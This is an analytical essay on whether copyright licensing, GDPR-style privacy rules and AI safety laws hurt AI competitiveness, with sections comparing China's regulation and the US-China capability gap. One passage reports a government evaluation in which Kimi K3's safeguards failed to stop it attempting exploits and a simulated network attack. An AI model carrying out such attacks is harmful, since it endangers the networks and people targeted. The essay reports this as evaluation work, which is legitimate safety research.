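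Few actual prices are public because most deals are confidential. One exception is HarperCollins's deal with Microsoft, which reportedly paid authors $2,500 for each book used in training. At that price, the roughly 480,000 works covered by Anthropic's settlement would have cost $1.2 billion, less than the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay for pirating them. The settlement was about 12 per cent of the $13 billion Anthropic raised from investors the same month.

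The result depends heavily on the number of books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, which at $2,500 each would have cost $17.5 billion, more than it had just raised. Many were presumably duplicates, and a publisher might discount such a large order. Still, a developer that can afford this price for a selected library may not be able to afford it for everything it would like to use.

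### Smaller developers

Licensing is a bigger burden for a small company because much of the cost doesn't depend on the company's size. Suppose a start-up with $10 million wants to train a medical model on 1,000 textbooks. At HarperCollins's price it would pay $2.5 million, a quarter of its money. The same bill would be trivial for Microsoft. The start-up would also need lawyers to negotiate with the publishers. CCIA's *AI and Copyright* (2025) warns that higher fixed costs like these would reduce competition between developers.

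Large companies also have data of their own. The British government pointed out that a company that owns a social media platform, or has an agreement with one, can train on what the platform's users post. Small developers don't have this source of data, and about 70 per cent of British AI companies have fewer than ten employees.

This is a better argument for an exception than the claim that frontier developers can't afford to pay, but it doesn't apply to every small company. Many build products on somebody else's model and never assemble a large training set. They would pay for licences indirectly, through the developer's prices, and the impact assessment found that data was not a major part of what AI costs its users.

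Public bodies can have the same difficulty as start-ups. *Copyright maximalism will stifle a research-intensive digital economy*, an opinion article in Times Higher Education, says that a British hospital trust must ask for permission again before giving another trust training data that contains copyrighted work. It calls this impossible at any scale. The obstacle here is more the number of permissions than the fees, so a collective licence could remove it without making the works free.

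### The supply of new work

A looser rule could help developers now but hurt them later if fewer people write or draw the things that future AI models need. The impact assessment cites a theoretical model by S. Alex Yang and Angela Zhang in which the effect of weak copyright depends on how much material already exists. It improves AI models without discouraging creators when material is plentiful, but when material is scarce, it leads people to create less, which makes later AI models worse.

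The assessment also cites Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam for the claim that permissive copyright could reduce the supply of human work, though their evidence is less direct than the citation suggests. They studied an online art platform, where pictures made with AI crowded out some human artists but increased variety, quality and total sales. Artists would face this competition even if developers had licensed every picture used in training.

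In *The economics of copyright and AI*, an analysis for the European Parliament, the Lausanne economist Peukert (2025) reports evidence that creators produce less after learning that developers have trained AI on their work. He also describes a fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, after ChatGPT appeared. Stronger copyright would probably not reverse that fall, since programmers answered questions there for free and left because they could ask a chatbot instead.

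Peukert built a model to compare four policies: a copyright exception, an exception with an opt-out, voluntary licensing, and statutory licensing, in which anyone may use the works for a fee set by a public authority. Statutory licensing did best under most of his assumptions, because developers get broad access and creators still have a reason to produce new work. An exception with an opt-out did worst, because it reduces the material available to developers and pays nothing towards new work. The EU has this rule, and the British government preferred it until March 2026.

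The ranking depends on how much AI models need fresh human work, which is uncertain because developers increasingly train on data that other models generate. It also depends on the authority setting a sensible fee and not spending too much on administration. Even so, Peukert recommends that developers pay, although Oxford Economics cites him in support of looser rules.

Competition also gives each country a reason to weaken its copyright law and leave other countries to pay authors. New books and pictures come from all over the world, so a small country that does this loses little future training data as long as other countries keep paying their authors. The strategy is riskier for a country with its own language. If Danish authors write less, nobody abroad is likely to replace them, and AI models may work less well for Danish users.

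## Do data protection and safety rules slow innovation?

Data protection law does slow some kinds of innovation. After the EU's GDPR took effect in May 2018, American investors funded fewer data-heavy European start-ups than they otherwise would have, and European firms stored less data. But these effects are too small to explain why Europe trails the United States in technology, and some of the best-known figures are exaggerated. There is less evidence on AI safety rules, mostly because they are so new.

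### Venture investment after the GDPR

Most studies of the GDPR use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group that a law affects with the change in a similar group that it doesn't. Suppose investors make 100 deals a month with European start-ups and 200 with American ones. A year after Europe passes a privacy law, the European figure is still 100, so a before-and-after comparison shows no harm. But American deals have grown by 50 per cent, to 300. If European deals would have grown as fast without the law, there would now be 150 a month, so the law reduced them by a third.

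That assumption is the weak point, because American deals might have grown faster for another reason, such as the US corporate tax cut that took effect in January 2018.

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) used two databases of investment deals to compare European ventures with those in the United States and the rest of the world. They found that European ventures fell behind in both the number of deals and the money raised after the GDPR took effect. MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* reports this as a 36 per cent fall in European investment, but adds that Europe was roughly flat while other places grew by about 50 per cent. On those figures, European investment lagged behind growth elsewhere rather than collapsing.

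Lobbyists and commentators often overlook this distinction. ITIF (2018), citing an early version of the study, said that venture capital invested in EU technology firms had "fallen by more than 50 percent". That version came out only six months after the law took effect. It found 18 per cent fewer deals, so the average deal must also have shrunk by about 40 per cent for the total to halve. A few very large deals can change that average a lot in so short a period.

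Still, two details suggest that the GDPR was at least partly responsible. The effect was much smaller after the EU passed the law in 2016 than after it took effect in 2018. It was also largest for new companies, companies that work with data and companies that sell to consumers. A privacy law should affect these companies most, whereas a tax cut would have helped American start-ups of every kind.

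Two of the same economists later ran a stricter test. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) added a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on data and industries that don't, so that a tax cut that helped all American start-ups equally would cancel out. They found that in Europe's data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2 per cent relative to the comparison groups. American investors also became less likely to lead a round, which involves evaluating the company and organizing the other investors.

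This result covers only one kind of funding round, and investment that Americans made alongside Europeans may have fallen less, but it is still good evidence for the competitiveness argument. The companies that lost American investors are also the ones most like AI start-ups.

### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the number of new ones by 47 per cent.

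They argued that the missing new apps were a serious loss because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as the total number of new apps. They estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. The loss would be only about 13 per cent if people could switch between apps much more easily than the authors assumed.

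The apps that left the Play Store are less of a concern. They had only about 3 per cent of total use, and the GDPR may not have caused most of them to leave. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day in March 2018, about two months before the GDPR took effect, while the number of apps in Apple's store stayed constant that spring.

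Janßen and colleagues found that apps requesting sensitive information were almost twice as likely to disappear within a quarter. The GDPR could explain this, but Google was also removing apps that collected such information without a privacy policy, which could explain it too.

The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss because it also happened in Apple's store, where Google's policies had no effect. However, Janßen and colleagues acknowledged that they had no unaffected group for comparison, since the GDPR covers any app with European users. A market slowing after ten years of growth could show a similar fall.

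Even if the GDPR caused all of these losses, they would barely support the competitiveness argument, because EU and foreign apps left the Play Store at similar rates. In the year after the law took effect, 42 per cent of apps from EU developers left. For apps from Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figure ranged from 38 to 50 per cent. Losses spread this evenly may be bad for consumers, but they don't put European developers at a disadvantage to foreign ones.

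### Firms' data and computing

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares firms in the EU with similar American firms in the same industry. It uses a global cloud computing company's records of how much data tens of thousands of firms stored and how much computing they used from 2015 to 2021.

Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26 per cent less data and used 15 per cent less computing than expected from the comparison with American firms. Some of this reduction was intended, because the law bars firms from keeping personal data they no longer need.

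Demirer and colleagues then estimated the cost in three steps.

1. The drop in storage was about as large as if data had become 22 per cent more expensive, once firms had paid for extra security and record-keeping.
2. Firms spend more than three times as much on computing as on data, so the combined cost of the two rose by only about 4 per cent.
3. Most firms spend far more on staff, buildings and equipment than on either, so total production costs rose by 0.6 per cent in software, 0.2 per cent in services and 0.1 per cent in manufacturing.

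A software firm that spends €10 million a year would therefore pay about €62,000 more. Across the industries in the study, the total cost is €18.1 billion a year. That is a lot of money for Europe as a whole, but each firm's share is rarely enough to make it uncompetitive.

The estimate is probably too low for AI developers, which spend a much larger share of their money on data and computing. It also leaves out innovation, because a firm's production costs don't reflect the products it never built for lack of data. The larger firms in the study faced smaller increases in the cost of data, so the law gave them an advantage over small competitors.

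### Why surveys mislead in both directions

In surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues, firms put the cost of complying with the GDPR at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. But the law affects more than 20 million firms. If each spent $1.7 million, the total would be more than $34 trillion, which is far more than the EU's annual output, so the firms in these surveys can't be typical.

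Surveys can overstate compliance costs. A firm with a large compliance project is more likely to answer a questionnaire about compliance than a small business that only had to update its privacy notice. Firms may count security work that they would have done anyway, and a survey taken when a law starts includes one-time set-up costs. Firms also know that reporting high costs might persuade legislators to relax the rule.

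But surveys can also miss the worst effects. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, more than a year after the GDPR took effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The researchers warned that these figures might be too low because only surviving developers could answer. A survey would also leave out people who read the rules and never started a company, and a founder may not know why an American investor stopped returning calls.

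### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. Some Italian programmers complained that the ban threatened their competitiveness. OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns, and the service returned at the end of the month.

The ban gave economists a rare chance to study what happens when a whole country suddenly loses an AI product. Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first results, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), before the ban ended. They used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.

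That number is much weaker evidence than it sounds because it counts only releases of finished software, which are rare, by programmers who listed an employer or other organization. The broader measures of output did not change significantly.

The same authors replaced the paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It used a larger sample and found no significant overall effect on output, although Italian programmers resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers briefly got more done without ChatGPT, perhaps because it had been giving them faulty code.

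Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, then looked at a much longer period.

| Study | Programmers | Period | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | About two weeks | Releases down about 50 per cent for two working days |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No significant overall change |
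| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Sixteen weeks | Down 6.4 per cent during the ban, then back to normal |

The last estimate is the most useful because it covers the whole ban and its aftermath. Programmers also took up fewer new programming languages while ChatGPT was unavailable. Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised beginners' productivity the most, but Kreitmeir and Raschky found the opposite, so the effect on beginners remains unclear.

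The ban was also easy to get around. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy within days. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The studies therefore measure the loss of one product at a time when few people relied on it for their work, so a similar ban today would probably do more damage.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT under data protection rules supports the claim that such rules can cut people off from leading AI products. The ban also made Italian programmers less productive. But the harm ended when the ban was lifted, and OpenAI chose to satisfy the regulator instead of leaving.

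### Bradford's rival explanation

European companies account for less than 4 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, while American companies account for 73 per cent. Critics of EU regulation often blame the rules for this gap. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect", instead attributes it to four other causes in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024).

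- **A fragmented market.** A start-up that expands from Lyon to Milan has to deal with a new set of national laws.
- **Weak capital markets.** Growing companies struggle to raise money in Europe.
- **Harsh bankruptcy laws.** Founders take fewer risks when failure is more costly.
- **Immigration policy.** Europe does too little to attract skilled people from abroad.

An article in ProMarket adds inflexible labour markets, which make it harder for skilled people to move within the EU.

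The size of the funding gap supports Bradford. According to *European Competitiveness, and How Not to Fix It*, a commentary on the Draghi report, European start-ups receive about 80 per cent less venture capital than American ones at every stage, or $20 for every $100. Even if ITIF was right that the GDPR halved European investment, and the effect was permanent, European start-ups would have received $40 without the law, and American start-ups would still have received two and a half times as much.

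Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, and it still has the largest AI sector in Europe. It also has London's financial industry, which fits Bradford's view that access to capital matters more than privacy law.

But Bradford goes too far in writing that the decision to regulate technology "is not where the problem lies". The investment studies found that regulation did harm, and it can worsen one of the four problems she identifies, Europe's weak capital markets. European start-ups need American investors partly because of that weakness, so a law that deters those investors does more damage than it would in a country with plenty of its own capital.

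Regulation can also ease one of those problems. Before the GDPR, each member state wrote the EU's privacy rules into its own law, and the results differed. A single regulation gave companies more uniform rules, which American AI companies say they want from Congress.

The EU can address the causes Bradford identifies without repealing its digital laws. One proposal, EU Inc., would create an optional type of company that every member state recognizes. ECFR's *EU Incorporated* warns that the proposal will reach its full potential only if the EU also makes progress on other reforms, including those to its capital markets.

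### The record of environmental rules

Companies have warned since the 1970s that environmental rules would make them uncompetitive, so economists have had far longer to check those warnings than the ones about AI. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2014) reviews the research on environmental rules. According to the Grantham Research Institute (2014), which published the review, few studies over 40 years found evidence of major harm.

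*Assessing the Economic Impacts of Environmental Policies* drew on a decade of OECD research and similarly found that environmental policies had relatively small effects on jobs, investment, trade and productivity, while reducing industrial emissions. The losses fell mainly on the least productive firms in heavily polluting industries, and more productive firms gained.

In a 1995 article that Abiri cites, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovate, and that the benefits can cover some or all of the cost of complying. Such rules do encourage cleaner technology, but the benefits generally don't seem large enough to cover the full cost. Abiri's remark that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" leaves out the public subsidies that also helped both carmakers.

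The comparison with AI is imperfect. A steel company can't easily move a furnace to another country, but an AI developer can rent computers there and train its next model on them, so relocation is a greater risk for AI. But pollution rules usually apply where the factory is, while a developer that moves abroad still has to follow the GDPR and the AI Act if it wants European customers.

Governments have also protected the industries most likely to suffer from environmental rules. The EU, for example, gave many heavy industries free permits to emit carbon. Some of the effects may therefore be small because of these exemptions, rather than because the full rules would have been harmless.

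The environmental record is least useful for judging the race claim. A steelmaker can stay in business for decades after its costs rise by 1 per cent. But if the first country to build self-improving AI gains a permanent lead, as the dominance doctrine holds, a delay of a few months could matter much more than a small increase in costs.

### From privacy law to AI safety rules

The GDPR is a poor guide to the cost of frontier safety laws because it applies to millions of firms, most of which have no privacy lawyer. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on very large developers, and its visible costs have been modest so far.

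The AI Act's high-risk rules are more like the GDPR because they will reach small companies in many industries. Those companies have some reason to worry, since the GDPR studies found that new ventures and smaller firms bore more of the burden. But the high-risk duties don't start to apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet observe what they cost.

Once the EU's high-risk AI rules take effect, economists could use the same design as Jin and colleagues to compare start-ups that make high-risk software with start-ups whose software those rules don't cover, in both Europe and the United States. Until then, strong investment in European AI won't show that the rules are harmless. Investors reacted to the GDPR mostly after it took effect, two years after the EU passed it.

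## Is China less regulated, and is that why it is catching up?

Chinese developers must pass a government review before they offer a chatbot to the public, which no American law requires. However, the review mainly covers political content, and Chinese courts have awarded copyright owners only small sums, so American companies have some grounds for complaint. Chinese models trail American ones by six weeks to nine months, depending on the measure. That gap has not clearly changed after any American rule.

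### What Chinese developers have to do

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, which include most public chatbots, and providers must file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures don't apply to a company that builds a model without offering it to the public in China, so the review can delay a launch without delaying the research behind it.

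Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical document, developers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. The finished model must refuse at least 95 per cent of test questions on forbidden subjects. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of questions it should answer, so developers can't pass by making it refuse everything about politics.

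An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company failed China's review the first time without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months (*China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, 2024). The American review that President Trump shelved was voluntary and limited to 90 days.

Chinese developers also face rules on labelling and personal data. Since September 2025, they have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. The Personal Information Protection Law has no general "legitimate interest" basis for processing personal data like the one European developers rely on, though it allows reasonable use of information that people have already made public. Its maximum fine is 5 per cent of annual turnover, compared with 4 per cent under the GDPR.

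In October 2026 the government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. If the government adopts the draft, some Chinese companies will need permission to compete abroad.

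### Censorship is not the same as safety

TC260-003 lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, but neither TC260-003 nor the Interim Measures does. A model can therefore pass the Chinese review and still pose the dangers that American legislators worry about.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits or attack a simulated company network. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The testers switched off some of the safeguards of the American models used for comparison to measure what those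 models could do, so the results don't show how much safer they are than Kimi K3 in normal use.

The premise that rivals avoid the cost of a rule is therefore half right. A Chinese developer probably doesn't have to do the catastrophe planning that California requires, but it does have to comply with censorship rules, which an American developer doesn't.

Enforcement also differs from the written rules. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. But the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the rules give the public little protection and mainly signal to companies that the government wants growth. She thinks this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones,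 at the risk of accidents later. Her argument supports the race claim better than anything in the Justice Department's filing.

### Training on copyrighted works in China

OpenAI's claim that Chinese developers have unfettered access to data misdescribes Chinese law. The Interim Measures require developers to use lawful sources and respect intellectual property. Commercial text and data mining is not among the uses that the Copyright Law allows without permission. Under TC260-003, developers should not collect web pages whose owners have forbidden it, for example in a robots.txt file. In New York, by contrast, Judge Stein treated such a file as only a request.

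Chinese courts have been more lenient than the written law. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that an AI service had infringed copyright by generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). It did not order the company to remove Ultraman from any training data, because the company had used somebody else's model.

A court in Hangzhou later held a platform liable because its users had trained and shared small add-on models that generated images of Ultraman, and awarded 30,000 yuan. The judges suggested that training itself could be lawful if the developer didn't aim to reproduce the original expression and didn't unreasonably harm the owner. This resembles Japan's statutory exception, but a Chinese developer can rely on it only if later courts agree.

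Some Chinese developers evidently aren't worried about copyright claims. *DeepSeek-VL* (2024) reports using about 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library, to help train a model that reads images. American developers have also used pirate libraries, but one of them, Anthropic, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the resulting lawsuit.

So Chinese law gives developers less freedom than American law has since the *Bartz* ruling, but Chinese developers risk much less money if they break the law. An American company that wants equal terms with DeepSeek has a better case for lower statutory damages than for a broader right to train.

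### How far behind are Chinese models?

To counter the race claim, Abiri cited leaderboard figures that put the American lead at 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Stanford University's next report put the lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The one-point increase may mean nothing.

Other measures give very different results. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, two of which developers could not have trained on. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), compares Kimi K3 with earlier American models on two indexes that combine many benchmarks. China Daily reports an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence.

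| Measure | Chinese models | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Best in March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 1.5 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 5 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Best after DeepSeek's September 2026 release | About 3 per cent |

A small percentage gap between two models' scores can correspond to a lag of many months. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, about 5 per cent below the 152 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored ten days later. But an American model, OpenAI's o3, had already passed 144.6 in April, so DeepSeek was more than seven months behind. The percentage also doesn't mean much because the index has no natural zero.

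The choice of tests also matters. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index comes from short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, where Kimi K3 is strong. Epoch's index accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, and Kimi K3 did poorly on hard mathematics. It was also weak at hacking. On average, it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack that UK AISI and CAISI used, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

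This helps explain why Stanford found that the two countries had swapped first place several times since early 2025, while Epoch's index had an American model in first place throughout. Epoch found that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

All these lags count the months since an American model was as good as the Chinese one is now. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese models will need to match the current leader. It is more relevant to policy, but it is a forecast. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would take about 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026.

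Market share is a separate measure. In the 30 days to early October, developers used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash more than any other model on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Chinese open models accounted for about 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over a year. That figure excludes the best American models, which can't be downloaded, and ChatGPT still had far more consumers worldwide. Chinese models are also often cheap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it for text.

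Popularity doesn't necessarily bring in much money, either. Z.ai, one of the leading Chinese developers, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026).

### Why the gap exists and why it changes

Money and chips probably explain most of the American lead. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). The Next Web (2026) puts the ratio of American to Chinese spending at 23 to 1 but says this may exaggerate the difference. One reason is that private investment figures exclude state money.

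American export controls restrict sales of the best chips to China. A former head of a Chinese government research institute told China Daily that Chinese-made chips use several software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying.

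But China has been catching up despite a shortage of chips. Bloomberg Intelligence attributes this progress to Chinese developers' efficient use of limited computing power, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Publishing models openly also helps, because every competitor can study them.

Talent could matter more in future. The Next Web reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, mostly in a single year. An American government worried about its lead could try to reverse this decline without changing any AI rules.

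The most disputed cause is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts cited in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said distillation was not the only explanation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking. That is plausible, because American models often refuse to write attacks, which leaves fewer answers to copy.

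scaling01 noticed that Chinese developers' scores had risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025 and thought distillation might be part of the reason. The analyst also offered more innocent explanations. Following somebody else is easier than finding the way, and developers can train specifically for popular benchmarks.

### Did any shift follow an American rule?

The gap Abiri cited narrowed between January 2024 and February 2025. For most of that time, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Few models, if any, passed that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 did, but xAI announced it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order.

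SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of American developers' lead then fell from about 15 per cent early in the year to 9 per cent in May, 6 per cent in June and 3 per cent after DeepSeek's September release. SB 53's modest reporting duties seem unlikely to have erased most of that lead in nine months, although the timing fits the race claim. Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews only in June, after much of the fall had happened.

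scaling01 gives a better reason to suspect regulation. The analyst thinks American companies were holding back their most capable models in July, partly because the legal position was uncertain for models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. More thorough safety testing may have added another month. If so, rules or the fear of them did shrink the lead in released models. But the companies still had the stronger models, so their lead in research would not have shrunk. A delay of this kind could cost OpenAI customers without helping China's army catch up.

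Companies also hold models back voluntarily. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview by late February 2026, about six weeks before the company announced it, and no law required Anthropic to wait.

### Does a small lead make every delay costly?

Defenders of the race claim can best reply that past rules were too light to matter, but a future rule could use up a narrow lead. A 30-day review would use up two thirds of the lead over Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, but less than a fifth of the lead on Epoch's index. If the lead is six to nine months, as David Sacks estimates, the review would use up an even smaller share, although Sacks is among the people most worried about delay.

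People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly think even a few weeks' lead could matter. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it plausible that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI starts to improve itself quickly. They also quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Chinese developers are still only months behind, but Anthropic's prediction was about the models that come next.

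A rule's effect on the lead also depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. If the lead is seven months and every American model waits 30 days for review, the lead in released models falls to six months and stays there, because the wait doesn't grow. If a rule instead slowed American research by 10 per cent, China would gain about 1.2 months a year and draw level in just under six years, assuming its own pace stayed the same.

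That last condition may not hold. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people should ask what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. They separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it gets from the United States, for instance through distillation or smuggled chips. If China relies heavily on copying, slower American releases would slow it too, and stopping the copying might protect the lead better than dropping a safety rule. But if China no longer needs American models, it would keep advancing while American developers slowed down.

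Abiri draws the opposite lesson from a small lead, arguing that it makes no sense to give up permanent safety for an advantage that disappears within months. This is a strong objection to the ten-year moratorium on state laws, which would have lasted about 17 times as long as a seven-month lead. It is a weaker objection to postponing one audit requirement for six months, because a legislature can still introduce the audit later, provided nothing goes badly wrong before then.
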